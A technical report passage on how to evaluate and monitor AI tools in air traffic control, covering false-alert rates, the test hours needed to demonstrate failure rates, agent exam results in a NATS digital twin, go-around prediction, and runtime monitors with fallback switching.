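### AI4REALNET's indicators for splitting and merging sectors

The right indicators also depend on the task. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues) describes the air traffic use case of AI4REALNET, a European research project that also covers power grids and railways. The task is sectorisation, which means deciding when to split an airspace sector or merge it with another. Supervisors currently do this using information scattered over several platforms. The proposed AI would monitor live data, predict when the layout needs to change, and either recommend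 a new layout or put it into effect. Some of these decisions are made one or two hours ahead, for example before a military exercise, and others within minutes, for example when a controller falls ill.

A sectorisation error, like an error in flow management, usually causes an overload. The number of minutes during which a sector exceeds its capacity would therefore be a more useful measure than losses of separation, which are rare and have many other causes. Needless splits would also be useful to count, since each one occupies a second team.

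The AI4REALNET project has defined 62 KPIs and 12 scenarios across its three domains, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, which covers the year to September 2025. They cover reliability, adaptability, efficiency, workload, trust and usability. The researchers test robustness with software that imitates cyberattacks and equipment failures, and measure resilience by how the system recovers afterwards. Measuring the two separately is useful for sectorisation, because a planner that copes fairly well with missing staff data could still take an hour to return to normal once the data come back.

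CORDIS does not break the 62 KPIs down by domain and gives no figures from air traffic tests. According to AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols*, the project plans to produce all its results in two validation campaigns. For now, AI4REALNET provides a way to organise an evaluation, but no evidence that an AI can run a sector plan reliably.

Some indicators also change meaning as automation increases. Mussi and colleagues describe a range from recommendations, through "management by consent", to full automation, in which people can revise a plan only after it has taken effect. At that last stage, the override rate measures reversals rather than rejected proposals. If reversing a poor merger would cause more disruption than keeping it, a supervisor will keep it, and the override rate will make the plans look better than they were.

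### False alerts when conflicts are rare

Suppose 1 pair of aircraft in 1,000 is in conflict. A detector finds 99 percent of conflicts (its sensitivity) and wrongly raises an alert for 1 percent of the other pairs. Most of its alerts will still be false because conflicts are so rare.

Out of 100,000 pairs, 100 are in conflict and the detector finds 99 of them. It also raises an alert for 1 percent of the remaining 99,900 pairs, which is 999. Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts are right, or about 9 percent. In general,

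share of alerts that are right = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where s is the sensitivity, b is the share of pairs in conflict and f is the false-alert rate. Perfect sensitivity would barely change the result. Cutting the false-alert rate to 0.1 percent would make about half the alerts right.

The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the traffic. In a quiet sector where 1 pair of aircraft in 10,000 is in conflict, the same detector is right in only 1 percent of its alerts, so a figure measured in a busy sector can't be applied to a night shift.

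The number of pairs grows faster than the number of aircraft. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the traffic roughly quadruples the false alerts if the rate per pair stays the same. A detector can dismiss most pairs immediately because the aircraft are far apart or at different levels. Including these easy pairs in a test makes the false-alert rate misleadingly low, so developers should state which pairs they counted.

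A false alert from an advisory system wastes the controller's time, and frequent false alerts make real ones easier to dismiss. If the system implements its decisions automatically, a false alert can cause it to issue an unnecessary clearance, and the resulting turn may put the aircraft in conflict with a third aircraft. Developers can reduce false alerts by requiring stronger evidence for each alert, but the system will then miss more conflicts or find them later.

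### How many hours without a failure

A system has to run for about 3/p hours without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below p per hour. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in T hours would be e^(−pT), which falls to 5 percent when pT is about 3.

Demonstrating a limit of 10⁻⁴ failures per flight hour therefore takes 30,000 flight hours without a failure, and a limit of 10⁻⁶ takes 3 million. A sector averaging ten aircraft around the clock would accumulate 30,000 flight hours in about four months and 3 million in about 34 years. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p, where p is the limit, so the 10⁻⁴ limit would take about 47,000 hours.

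Testing in many sectors at once is faster: all of Europe's traffic, at about 21 million flight hours a year, would supply 3 million hours in less than two months. But a sector that contributed 1 percent of those hours would have only 30,000, enough to support a claim of 10⁻⁴ per flight hour for that sector. If its crossing routes cause errors that do not occur elsewhere, the European average will not reveal them.

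The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure. If reviewers find only half the dangerous errors, the system needs twice as many hours with no detected failure. After any change to the model, hours flown with the old version are no longer direct evidence about the version in use. A provider that retrained its model every year could therefore never collect 34 years of direct evidence on any one version.

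The same arithmetic applies to individual cases. Showing that a detector misses fewer than 1 percent of conflicts requires about 300 conflicts with no misses. If 1 in 1,000 pairs of aircraft is in conflict, finding that many means examining about 300,000 pairs. Developers can gather difficult cases much faster in a simulator, and an examiner can learn more from each case by judging how the system works as well as whether it failed.

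### AI agents in a controller-training exam

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) used an exam designed for people. The exam comes from the first course that new en-route trainees take at NATS, the UK's main air traffic service provider. The five-month course follows requirements set by the UK regulator. Trainees practise on about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, then take final exercises they have not seen before.

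The researchers worked with controllers and instructors for a year to adapt the course for software. They kept four of the six competencies that instructors normally grade (safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors) and left out radio communication and human factors. The agents sent their instructions directly to the simulator, and agreements with neighbouring sectors were fixed in advance, so the test was narrower than the one a trainee sits.

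Two prototype agents took the test. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, training materials and instructors' comments. Falcon plans a path for every aircraft and adjusts the plans with an optimisation algorithm to find efficient paths that meet its safety constraints. Neither is a neural network trained on recorded traffic, so the results do not show how a learned agent would perform. Carvell and colleagues note that ARGOS, the system planned at Maastricht, also relies on heuristics rather than recent AI techniques.

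Each agent controlled three 30-minute exercises while an instructor watched. The instructor graded each competency on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and wrote a report giving reasons. A certified assessor then read all the reports and gave each competency a final grade of satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. No fixed limit on errors applies, so an assessor may excuse a small isolated mistake but not a repeated flaw in technique.

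| Agent and test date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four competencies |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Falcon did well in coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. Its grade for controlling was weaker, partly because it tended to use highly optimised paths rather than the orderly, repeatable methods that instructors teach.

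The first report on Hawk listed three aircraft that left the sector at the wrong level. The assessor also found that Hawk sometimes made short-term plans without considering the wider situation. Its developers changed the rules so that it identified conflicts earlier, positioned aircraft in advance and gave more priority to exit levels. In August every aircraft left at its agreed level. The written reports were useful because the developers could not have worked out what to change from a score of two out of four.

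The improvement is good evidence that Hawk became better at these exercises. It is weaker evidence about other traffic, because there were only three exercises and the developers had acted on comments from the first round. Further versions of the exam and real sectors would test Hawk better.

Grades from human assessors also vary. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 scenarios, some controlled by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, far above what random scores produced, and the grades were about as consistent for agents as for people. They call this agreement strong, but two instructors could still easily disagree about a borderline candidate, which is a reason to use several reports and a separate assessor.

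### Why agents can avoid every loss of separation and still fail on safety

Falcon had no losses of separation in any exercise, yet the assessor wrote that in several situations "safety was not ensured". Hawk also maintained separation throughout, but the assessor noted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

Controllers ensure separation by issuing clearances that will keep aircraft apart even without further instructions. Suppose a pilot flying at 30,000 feet wants to climb to 36,000, and another aircraft is crossing the flight path at 34,000. If the controller clears the first aircraft to 33,000 feet, it will stay at least 1,000 feet below the second whatever its rate of climb. The controller can clear it to climb higher after the two aircraft have passed.

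If the controller clears the first aircraft straight to 36,000 feet, the outcome depends on how fast it climbs. Suppose the two aircraft will come within 5 miles of each other in three minutes. At 2,000 feet a minute, the first aircraft reaches 36,000 feet in time. At 1,500 feet a minute, it is only at 34,500 feet by then, 500 feet above the other. The clearance was equally unsafe in both cases, but only the slower climb would add to the count of losses of separation.

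A short test makes that count even less informative. If the sector held ten aircraft on average, an agent's three exercises came to 15 flight hours. If no losses occurred in that time, the 3/p rule shows only that the rate is below one loss every five flight hours. An assessor can learn much more from six failures to ensure separation in the same exercises.

These failures also matter if the AI stops. If the aircraft's last clearances keep them separated, the controller taking over has time to understand the traffic. But if the AI was relying on a turn it had planned for a minute later, the controller inherits a conflict without knowing about the planned turn.

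Researchers at NATS and its partners are trying to quantify this principle. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure called technical safety. Software projects each aircraft's path with wide margins for uncertainty and checks whether separation is guaranteed without further intervention. The indicator could be the share of clearances that pass. Its value will depend heavily on the margins, since narrow margins will pass risky clearances and very wide margins will fail ordinary, sound ones.

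Human assessors remain useful even if the measure works. An optimiser scored only on losses of separation gets the same score for keeping aircraft 5.1 miles apart as for keeping them 10 miles apart. Developers can add technical safety to the score, but the optimiser may then find clearances that satisfy the formula but that an experienced controller would reject. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) similarly says that runtime metrics do not fully capture whether an agent's intentions are appropriate. Its test system lets controllers inspect an agent's plans, replay a run and take over individual aircraft.

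### What simulated hours can add

The agents' exam ran in a digital twin, a simulation built from data about the real system it represents. This one comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The twin can replay recorded traffic or predict how aircraft would respond to different clearances.

Simulation removes one of the main obstacles to measuring missed conflicts, because a conflict can run to its end with no one in danger. Researchers can also repeat the same traffic with and without the AI, withhold radar updates to test robustness, and create conflicts that would take years to appear in live traffic.

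All this is useful only if simulated aircraft behave like real ones. Keane and colleagues set out an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence for it. Their claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for training and testing agents, and they divide the argument into four parts:

1. The data entering the twin match the real world.
2. The virtual airspace reproduces those data correctly.
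3. The trajectory predictor matches recorded flights.
4. The connection to the AI agents preserves accuracy, and assessors can measure and understand what the agents do.

Each part relies on the ones before it. If the stored clearances are wrong, even a perfect trajectory predictor will predict the wrong positions. One known error is that the system records "descend when ready" clearances as "descend now". The team corrects these records by using radar tracks to see when the pilot started to descend.

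For the third part, the researchers compare both average predictions and the spread of possible trajectories. They want the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to contain the real outcome 95 percent of the time. It must also be reasonably narrow, since a range wide enough to contain everything would be useless to an agent.

Keane and colleagues report detailed results for descending Boeing 737-800s. The distributions of simulated and recorded times to the bottom of descent differ by 31.8 seconds. An aircraft descending at 2,000 feet a minute loses about 1,000 feet in that time, which is the vertical separation minimum. The figure comes from comparing many flights and is not the error on any one of them, but it suggests caution about using the twin to judge close vertical crossings. They have set no fixed limit for failure on this measure, and so far judge the results partly by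 whether the distributions look alike and whether new versions improve on old ones.

The exam sector is easier to reproduce because the college simulator's own aircraft model is available. Carvell and colleagues compared the two simulators on the three exercises and found average horizontal errors of about a quarter of a nautical mile or less. Between 92 and 100 percent of aircraft stayed within the limits of 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet. The team checked the remaining aircraft by hand to make sure their deviations did not create or remove a conflict.

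Keane and colleagues are assuring the twin's accuracy and realism rather than its safety, and they do not yet claim to have done so. They say operational use would require stricter limits and a search for ways the system could fail. It may also require a joint assurance case for the twin and the agent, because the two together could behave in ways that separate tests would not reveal.

Simulated hours cannot establish an AI's failure rate if the simulator leaves out situations that cause failures. The Bluebird twin does not yet support holding patterns or conditional clearances, and its data exclude aircraft in an emergency. Suppose one real flight hour in 10,000 contains something that a simulator cannot represent. If the AI failed every time this happened, its failure rate would be at least 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, but these failures would never appear in simulation. Even three million simulated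 hours without a failure would not establish a rate of 10⁻⁶. The developer needs other evidence of how the AI handles the missing situations, or a way to keep the AI out of them.

Running one exercise 10,000 times with slightly different winds gives a lot of information about that exercise, but not 10,000 independent samples of air traffic. Agents trained in a simulator may also have learned its peculiarities, and more testing in the same simulator will not reveal this.

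New scenarios help with the first of these difficulties. Project Bluebird uses large language models to place aircraft on routes so that a scenario contains a chosen number of conflicts. Keane and colleagues require a perfect score on basic tests of whether the model followed the request, and GPT-5 achieved this when it received feedback from the software on its mistakes. The scenarios also have to resemble real traffic, which is harder to check. If developers make conflicts a hundred times as common as in reality, they must correct for that before quoting a failure rate per flight hour.

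*Realtime validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity* (2026) reports that suggestions from ASTRA, a tool for predicting complex traffic, reduced workload and improved safety in simulations. Controllers and flow managers responded well to the concept but asked for more realistic scenarios. How far the gains would carry over to a control centre depends partly on how realistic the simulations were.

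Project Bluebird also plans a shadow trial, in which agents receive live data but do not control the aircraft. This avoids many simulation errors, but only until the agent and the controller first differ on a clearance. If the agent would have turned an aircraft that the controller left alone, the live traffic cannot show what would have happened after the turn. A shadow trial therefore provides strong evidence about an agent's predictions but weaker evidence about a sequence of control decisions.

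### How prediction errors become delay and risk: go-arounds

SafeOPS, a European research project that ended in 2022, traced how prediction errors affect an airport. It studied go-arounds, in which pilots abandon a landing and climb away. *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Beller, Humm et al., 2022) gives the European average as 3 per 1,000 approaches. Most go-arounds are routine, but they become difficult when the tower controller has just cleared another aircraft for take-off and the two climb-out routes conflict.

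Pilots report a go-around only after they have the aircraft under control, so the controller may learn of it late. SafeOPS proposed using machine learning to warn of likely go-arounds in advance, so that the controller could keep the departing aircraft on the ground.

SafeOPS designed the tool for a precision of about 90 percent, meaning that about nine in ten of its predictions are right, even though it would then predict only about 20 percent of go-arounds. Controllers had said that they did not know how to act on a probability during busy periods. According to CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows*, they accepted that the tool would miss some go-arounds as long as they could have 90 percent confidence in the ones it did predict.

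At those rates, 30,000 approaches would produce the following results:

| | Aircraft goes around | Aircraft lands |
|---|---|---|
| Tool predicts a go-around | 18 | 2 |
| Tool makes no prediction | 72 | 29,908 |

Each of the two false predictions could hold a departure unnecessarily. SafeOPS's *Impact Evaluation of an Ai-driven Decision Support Tool*, which reports simulations with controllers, found that false predictions reduce capacity and increase workload. It gives the prototype's precision as about 87 percent, slightly below the design figure.

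In the 72 missed cases, controllers have to react as they do today. This should be no worse than working without the tool, provided that they do not treat the absence of a prediction as a sign that the aircraft will land. The table shows that 2.4 approaches in 1,000 still end in a go-around when the tool makes no prediction, compared with 3.0 in 1,000 without the tool. Beller and colleagues warn that controllers should not base a take-off clearance on the absence of a prediction, and recommend training on this point.

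Suppose a more sensitive version found 80 percent of go-arounds, but only 30 percent of its predictions were right. Over the same 30,000 approaches, it would find 72 go-arounds instead of 18 and make 168 false predictions instead of 2. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the extra 54 go-arounds would have been dangerous, and at a quiet airport hardly any of them may be.

Precision and the share of go-arounds found also do not measure timing. The simulations showed a safety benefit when a correct prediction came before the take-off clearance. If a correct prediction comes later, the controller may cancel the clearance while the departing aircraft is already accelerating, which increases the risk that it will run off the runway. Beller and colleagues considered such harm highly unlikely, but an indicator for this tool should count only predictions that arrive in time to use.

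The difference between false and missed predictions would matter more if the system's decisions were implemented automatically. If the system could only hold departures, a false prediction of a go-around would cause a delay. If it could also release departures whenever it predicted no go-around, a missed one could lead to a conflict just above the runway. The same model, with the same error rates, would need a much stricter safety case if it could release departures.

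SafeOPS did not carry out a full safety assessment or thoroughly investigate the tool's reliability, and Beller and colleagues list both as further work. They also recommend that developers first consider solutions without AI. Some controllers had told them they would be satisfied with a fast, dependable signal that a go-around had started. This would give less warning, but it would be easier to certify and could in principle cover every go-around instead of one in five.

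The project could run only a small number of simulations with controllers, too few to estimate the risk of a rare loss of separation. *Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a statistical method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. To estimate a probability of one in a million, for example, it might use six stages that each have a probability of one in ten, starting each stage from the most dangerous cases in the one before. This takes thousands of runs instead of many millions. No controller can sit through thousands of runs, so software has to take the controller's place, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the software imitates what a busy controller would do.

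## Monitors that decide when the AI should not be relied on

A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks an AI's inputs, outputs or operating conditions while the AI runs, to determine whether it can be relied on at that moment. Test results don't show this, because they describe how the AI has performed on average. When an input, output or operating condition crosses a limit, the monitor starts the fallback, the planned way of working that replaces the AI.

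Under EASA's 2024 guidance, developers should monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain, whether outputs stay within performance limits, and whether the AI's stated confidence is high enough. They have to specify the limits themselves.

| Reason for fallback | What the monitor measures | What it compares this with | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or stale surveillance data | Time since each aircraft's last measured position | Normal update interval | Aircraft that never appeared in the data |
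| Falsified or jammed positions | Jumps in position, quality codes | The aircraft's own track, radar | False positions that move away slowly |
| Traffic or weather outside the design domain | Aircraft types, traffic mix, wind, temperature | Ranges and proportions in the test data | Conditions nobody thought to list |
| High uncertainty | Width of the predicted range | A limit based on past errors | Errors with a narrow stated range |
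| Output that breaks a rule | Distances, levels and airspace along the proposed path | Written rules | Poor outputs that break no rule |
| Late output | Time from position data to answer | Deadline for acting | Wrong answers that arrive on time |
| Slow drift | Errors over weeks or months | Errors at the time of approval | Decline in a small group of flights |

### Missing, old and false positions

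Tracking software often fills short gaps in radar data by moving an aircraft along its last known course. The symbol on the display keeps moving along that course even if the aircraft has turned, and at 480 knots an aircraft covers 4 nautical miles in 30 seconds. A monitor that checks only the track's time stamp will not detect this, so monitors should use the age of the last real measurement.

False positions are harder to detect. Most airliners calculate their position from satellite signals and broadcast it with codes that indicate its quality. A simple monitor would reject positions with poor codes. Park, Lee and Son (2026), in *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, examined 607 million such broadcasts over Northeast Asia from December 2025 to February 2026. They confirmed 3,065 abnormal positions broadcast while an official warning about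 unreliable GPS was in force in South Korean airspace, and more than 99 percent had codes good enough to pass that check.

Park and colleagues instead compared each suspicious position with a curve fitted through the same aircraft's other reports. They started with 54,309 reports that implied a speed above 650 metres a second, or about 1,260 knots. Badly synchronised receiver clocks can cause such jumps even when the reported position is correct, and the comparison removed most of these cases. The remaining positions formed 250 events, each involving at least two aircraft, and the method found none in the four weeks before the warning. The match with the warning is encouraging, but the warning does not give the exact times and places of interference, so the share of events the method missed is unknown. In live use, the method would also have to assess each position before later reports arrived.

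A slow shift can escape this check. If a false signal moves an aircraft's apparent position by 10 metres a second, the error reaches 3.2 nautical miles after 10 minutes without any sudden jump. Radar can reveal the error because it measures position independently, but only where there is coverage.

Monitoring in service is still incomplete. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (September 2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the FAA had no defined real-time monitoring for all jamming and spoofing threats. It also found that text messages to aircraft lack strong authentication, so an attacker could send a false message cancelling a clearance. A monitor that checks only the AI's outputs would not detect this message, because the AI did not send it.

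### Conditions outside the design domain

A range check can easily detect an aircraft type or wind speed that the tests did not cover, but it is less useful for detecting an unusual mix of traffic. If eight aircraft in ten are climbing one morning instead of the usual two, every flight may be within range even though the AI has rarely handled such traffic. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* therefore includes distributions as well as ranges in its definition of the domain. EASA also asks for both, but acknowledges that monitoring becomes much harder with complex inputs such as images.

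If the traffic is outside the learned component's domain but still within the whole system's domain, EASA expects other functions to deliver the intended service. If it is outside the whole system's domain, the service cannot continue as intended, and alerts and procedures have to keep the operation safe.

EUROCONTROL's climb-rate network shows how an input check can hide a problem. Its software can replace an invalid input with an acceptable value. If it replaced an unknown aircraft type with a common one, the network would return a plausible climb rate for the wrong aircraft. The software should flag each replacement or use the old climb calculation instead, which EUROCONTROL has kept. When EASA described the project, tests with unknown airports and aircraft types had not yet taken place.

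Unusual inputs are not always dangerous, so Lin, Kaur and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* for monitoring the safety property itself. In air traffic control, that property could be the predicted distance between aircraft. An unfamiliar aircraft that is alone in its sector would then not trigger a fallback. But predicting that distance may require the same model whose reliability is in doubt, so a domain check is still useful.

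### Uncertainty estimates

Many trajectory models can give a range of possible positions. *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data* (2026) describes a model that combines eight neural networks, each trained from different starting values. The combined range widens when the networks disagree. A monitor can reject a prediction if the range is too wide to show that two aircraft will stay apart. However, networks trained on the same data can make the same errors.

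Another method, conformal prediction, bases the range on measured errors. Developers measure the model's errors on a set of flights kept aside, find the margin that covers 95 percent of them, and add it to each side of a new prediction. If the margin is 1.5 miles and the model predicts a 7-mile separation between two aircraft, the low end of the range is 5.5 miles and the pair passes a 5-mile test. With a margin of 2.5 miles, the low end is 4.5 miles and the pair fails. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses the same kind of worst-case test to trigger a safety override.

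The 95 percent is only an average, so the range can fail much more often for climbing aircraft than for cruising ones. The figure also depends on new flights resembling those the developers set aside. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) warns that the ranges can be misleading when the data change.

Models differ in how reliable their uncertainty estimates remain in unfamiliar conditions. *FlowATC* (2026) tested trajectory models on forecasts further ahead than their training had covered. The FlowATC model's probabilities stayed about as reliable as before, while those of an older type of model became increasingly inaccurate. For road traffic, *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) reports that forecasts in unfamiliar conditions often still look plausible and that the stated uncertainty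 does not rise. A service provider should therefore test a model's uncertainty estimates on traffic unlike the training data before using them to trigger fallbacks.

### Late outputs and slow drift

A correct answer can arrive too late to use, so the monitor should also enforce a deadline for the AI's answers. It should start timing when the radar measures the aircraft's positions, because even a quickly computed answer is late if the data is old.

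EUROCONTROL runs its climb-rate network inside the process that calculates trajectories because a connection to a separate server would be too slow. But if that process fails, the whole flow-management system fails. A timer used as a monitor should run outside that process, since otherwise it could stop when the process does.

Drift is a gradual change in traffic, or in the AI's errors, after the system enters service. For example, airlines buy new aircraft and routes change. EASA asks developers to record operational data and define measures, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance, so they can check whether their design assumptions still hold. In 2024, EASA said specific guidance on this was still needed outside aircraft certification.

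A cumulative sum (CUSUM) can detect changes too small to stand out on any one day. If a climb-rate model's average daily error was 200 feet a minute at approval, the monitor could update a running total as follows:

total = max(0, previous total + today's average error − 230)

While the daily error stays near 200 feet a minute, the total stays near zero. If the daily error rises to 260, the total grows by 30 a day and reaches an alarm limit of 300 in ten days. An alarm set at 300 feet a minute on the daily error would never go off. Raising the limit on the total to 600 would reduce false alarms but double the delay.

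Aircraft in climb normally produce larger prediction errors than aircraft in cruise, so a busy morning of departures can look like drift. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) addresses a similar problem on roads by adapting CUSUM to recognise periods of normally low and normally high error, which reduced both false alarms and detection delays. Air traffic monitors could keep separate totals for climb, cruise and descent, and for each aircraft type with enough flights.

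This method suits trajectory errors because radar shows an aircraft's true path within minutes. Errors in conflict resolution are harder to count, for the same reason that missed conflicts are hard to count in live traffic.

These expectations may become rules. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (November 2025) reported that EASA had opened the first of two stages of rulemaking on trustworthy AI. In 2026, EASA listed performance monitoring among the evidence that an AI works safely within its declared domain.

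### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance uses a simpler program to check the output of a complex one. It works because checking a clearance is much easier than finding a good one. The aircraft industry already has a standard for it, ASTM F3269, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a related safety filter on an F-16.

In conflict resolution, the AI proposes a clearance and the checker tests it against the separation rules. A switch then passes on the proposal or selects a safer alternative. The time limits, turns and margins in this example are illustrative:

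```
function RESOLVE(conflict):
    traffic = latest positions, levels and clearances
    if traffic is stale, suspect or outside the design domain:
        return ALERT_CONTROLLER

    proposal = AI(conflict, traffic), waiting at most 2 seconds
    if proposal arrived
       and its uncertainty is below the limit
       and SAFE(proposal):
        return proposal

    for each option in [stop at next free level,
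                        turn 20° left, turn 20° right]:
        if SAFE(option):
            return option
    return ALERT_CONTROLLER

function SAFE(clearance):
    traffic = latest positions, levels and clearances
    if traffic is stale or suspect:
        return NO
    if clearance exceeds the aircraft's limits
       or enters closed airspace:
        return NO
    for each other aircraft in traffic:
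        for each 5-second step in the next 10 minutes:
            h = smallest horizontal distance within the margins
            v = smallest vertical distance within the margins
            if h < 5 nautical miles and v < 1,000 feet:
                return NO
    return YES
```

The checker reads the traffic again because another aircraft may have received a clearance while the AI was working. If the position data are bad, the program alerts the controller immediately, since it would have to test the simple turns with the same bad data.

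With 20 other aircraft, each check takes at most 2,400 comparisons. The code is short enough for developers to trace every line to a requirement, so they can build it to a stricter assurance level than the AI. But the checker would pass a clearance that leads to a conflict in the eleventh minute, so its checks must cover the whole time the clearance has to remain safe without another instruction. The margins must also cover the 1.3 miles by which two aircraft flying towards each other close between steps.

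EASA calls this extra layer safety risk mitigation. Under its objective SRM-01, developers check whether they can fully meet the objectives for learning assurance and explainability, and they need the layer if they cannot. They are more likely to need it when the AI level is higher or the function is more critical. Under SRM-02, they can monitor the AI's output and switch to a conventional backup when necessary, or let the user switch the AI off. The layer cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment or in security, and it may have to meet requirements for independence from the AI.

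EASA gives a safety net as an example of a conventional backup. If an air traffic service provider used its existing conflict alert as the backup, it would have to avoid counting the alert twice, because the risk budget may already include it as a separate barrier.

### When overriding the AI does not help

Adding a checker does not necessarily make a system safer. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, tested two kinds of protection in simulated drone traffic. A learned program changed the speeds of about 65 drones per episode to keep them apart, while the researchers falsified position and speed data to make dangerous encounters look safe. They counted a near collision whenever two drones came within 100 metres.

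Both methods estimated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the false data. One method, an action filter, then tested whether the program's choice would let a safety score, based on distance and closing speed, fall by more than 20 percent in the next second. If so, the filter substituted another speed change. The other method, an observation filter, gave the estimate to the program and let it choose the response.

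The action filter did not measurably improve the drones' safety, even at its most cautious setting, where it overrode almost every decision when the data were only slightly wrong. Zongo and Wei attribute this to the filter's one-second test, which interrupted manoeuvres the program had learned to carry out over many seconds. The observation filter cut near collisions from an average of 0.24 to 0.02 per episode.

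When the data were accurate, however, near collisions rose from 2 to 8 in 100 episodes with the observation filter on, though counts this small could differ by chance. If the increase is real, always keeping the filter on would be worthwhile only if the data were degraded in more than about one episode in six, judging by the degradation levels for which Zongo and Wei give figures. A separate interference monitor could switch the filter on when needed.

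These results come from drones that could only change speed. The checker in the example above looks ten minutes ahead, so the explanation may not apply to it. Zongo and Wei also point out that an action filter can offer a formal guarantee that does not depend on the learned program, which may matter for certification. Service providers should still compare the complete system with and without the checker before claiming that it improves safety.

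### Choosing when to switch

A sensitive monitor catches more failures but also starts more needless fallbacks. A sector that operates all year has about 100,000 five-minute periods. If the AI is unreliable in 100 of them, three settings might give these results:

| Setting | Failures caught | False-trigger rate | Missed failures a year | Needless fallbacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95% | 2% | 5 | 1,998 |
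| Medium | 80% | 0.2% | 20 | 200 |
| Tolerant | 50% | 0.01% | 50 | 10 |

The medium setting causes about 1,800 fewer needless fallbacks than the sensitive setting but misses 15 more failures. It is the better choice if a missed failure does less than 120 times as much harm as a needless fallback. The tolerant setting causes 190 fewer needless fallbacks than the medium setting but misses 30 more failures, so it is better only if a missed failure does less than about six times as much harm as a needless fallback.

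A missed failure does more harm when clearances take effect automatically, which favours a more sensitive monitor. But the sensitive setting would needlessly hand traffic to the controller more than five times a day, and each handover carries some risk.

The condition for switching back to the AI should be stricter than the condition for switching away from it. If the monitor used a single limit of 2 miles of uncertainty and the estimate kept moving between 1.9 and 2.1, control could pass back and forth every few minutes. The system could instead switch away from the AI when uncertainty rises above 2 miles, and allow it to return only after uncertainty has stayed below 1.5 miles for ten minutes.

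An alarm is also evidence that something may be wrong. With the medium setting, 80 of the 280 alarms in a year are genuine, or 29 percent. If any fault persists, one normal reading after an alarm still leaves about a 7 percent chance that the AI is unreliable, compared with 0.1 percent in an ordinary period. Bringing the chance below 0.1 percent would take four independent normal readings. Readings from the same monitor are rarely independent, so staff should also find out what caused the alarm before restoring the AI.

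### Confident errors inside the domain

The hardest errors to catch are wrong answers that the AI gives with low stated uncertainty in conditions it is supposed to handle. One cause is missing information. *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace* (2026) notes that controllers do not know an aircraft's mass or performance settings. EUROCONTROL's network receives inputs such as the aircraft type, operator and departure airport, but not the mass. Two flights can therefore have identical inputs but climb at different rates.

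If an AI clears the heavier aircraft to climb across another's path, all its inputs may be within range, and several networks may predict the same wrong climb rate. The clearance will also pass the separation test if the checker uses that rate. A better checker would use wide margins, as the technical safety measure does, and test the slowest and fastest climbs the aircraft could plausibly make.

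Monitoring can also continue after the clearance. In the earlier example of a climb through another aircraft's level, the slower aircraft would already be 500 feet too low after one minute, which leaves two minutes to act. But aircraft can switch abruptly from one mode of climb to another in normal flight, so the monitor has to allow for this.

An independent check that uses a different method may catch errors that similar networks share. CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness* describes AISA, a research project that represented aircraft and their relationships as a network of facts. The project's software used these facts to check whether the output of another tool, such as a conflict alert, matched the traffic. In simulations, it reacted to incorrect outputs that controllers sometimes missed, but CORDIS gives no detection or false-alarm rates.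 Controllers generally disliked hearing its information as recorded speech, because they expect only pilots to talk to them.

For some tasks, developers can check every answer in advance. The onboard collision-avoidance system ACAS X uses a very large precalculated table, which researchers want to compress with neural networks. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework* describes a hybrid design that ensures the compressed data remain correct. Developers can check the compressed data against the original table, but no such table exists for conflict resolution in a busy sector.

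Confident errors limit how much a monitor can reduce risk. In the earlier example, the limit for automatic implementation was one dangerous error per million flight hours. If the AI made one per 10,000 hours, a monitor would have to catch 99 percent of them. But if 5 percent were confident errors that the monitor could not detect, the remaining rate would be at least five times the limit.

Proving that a monitor catches 99 percent of the AI's dangerous errors is also difficult. As with missed conflicts, it takes about 300 cases without a miss. If the AI makes one dangerous error per 10,000 flight hours, collecting 300 in service would take 3 million hours, as long as proving the original limit without a monitor.

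## Fallback modes and the traffic they can carry

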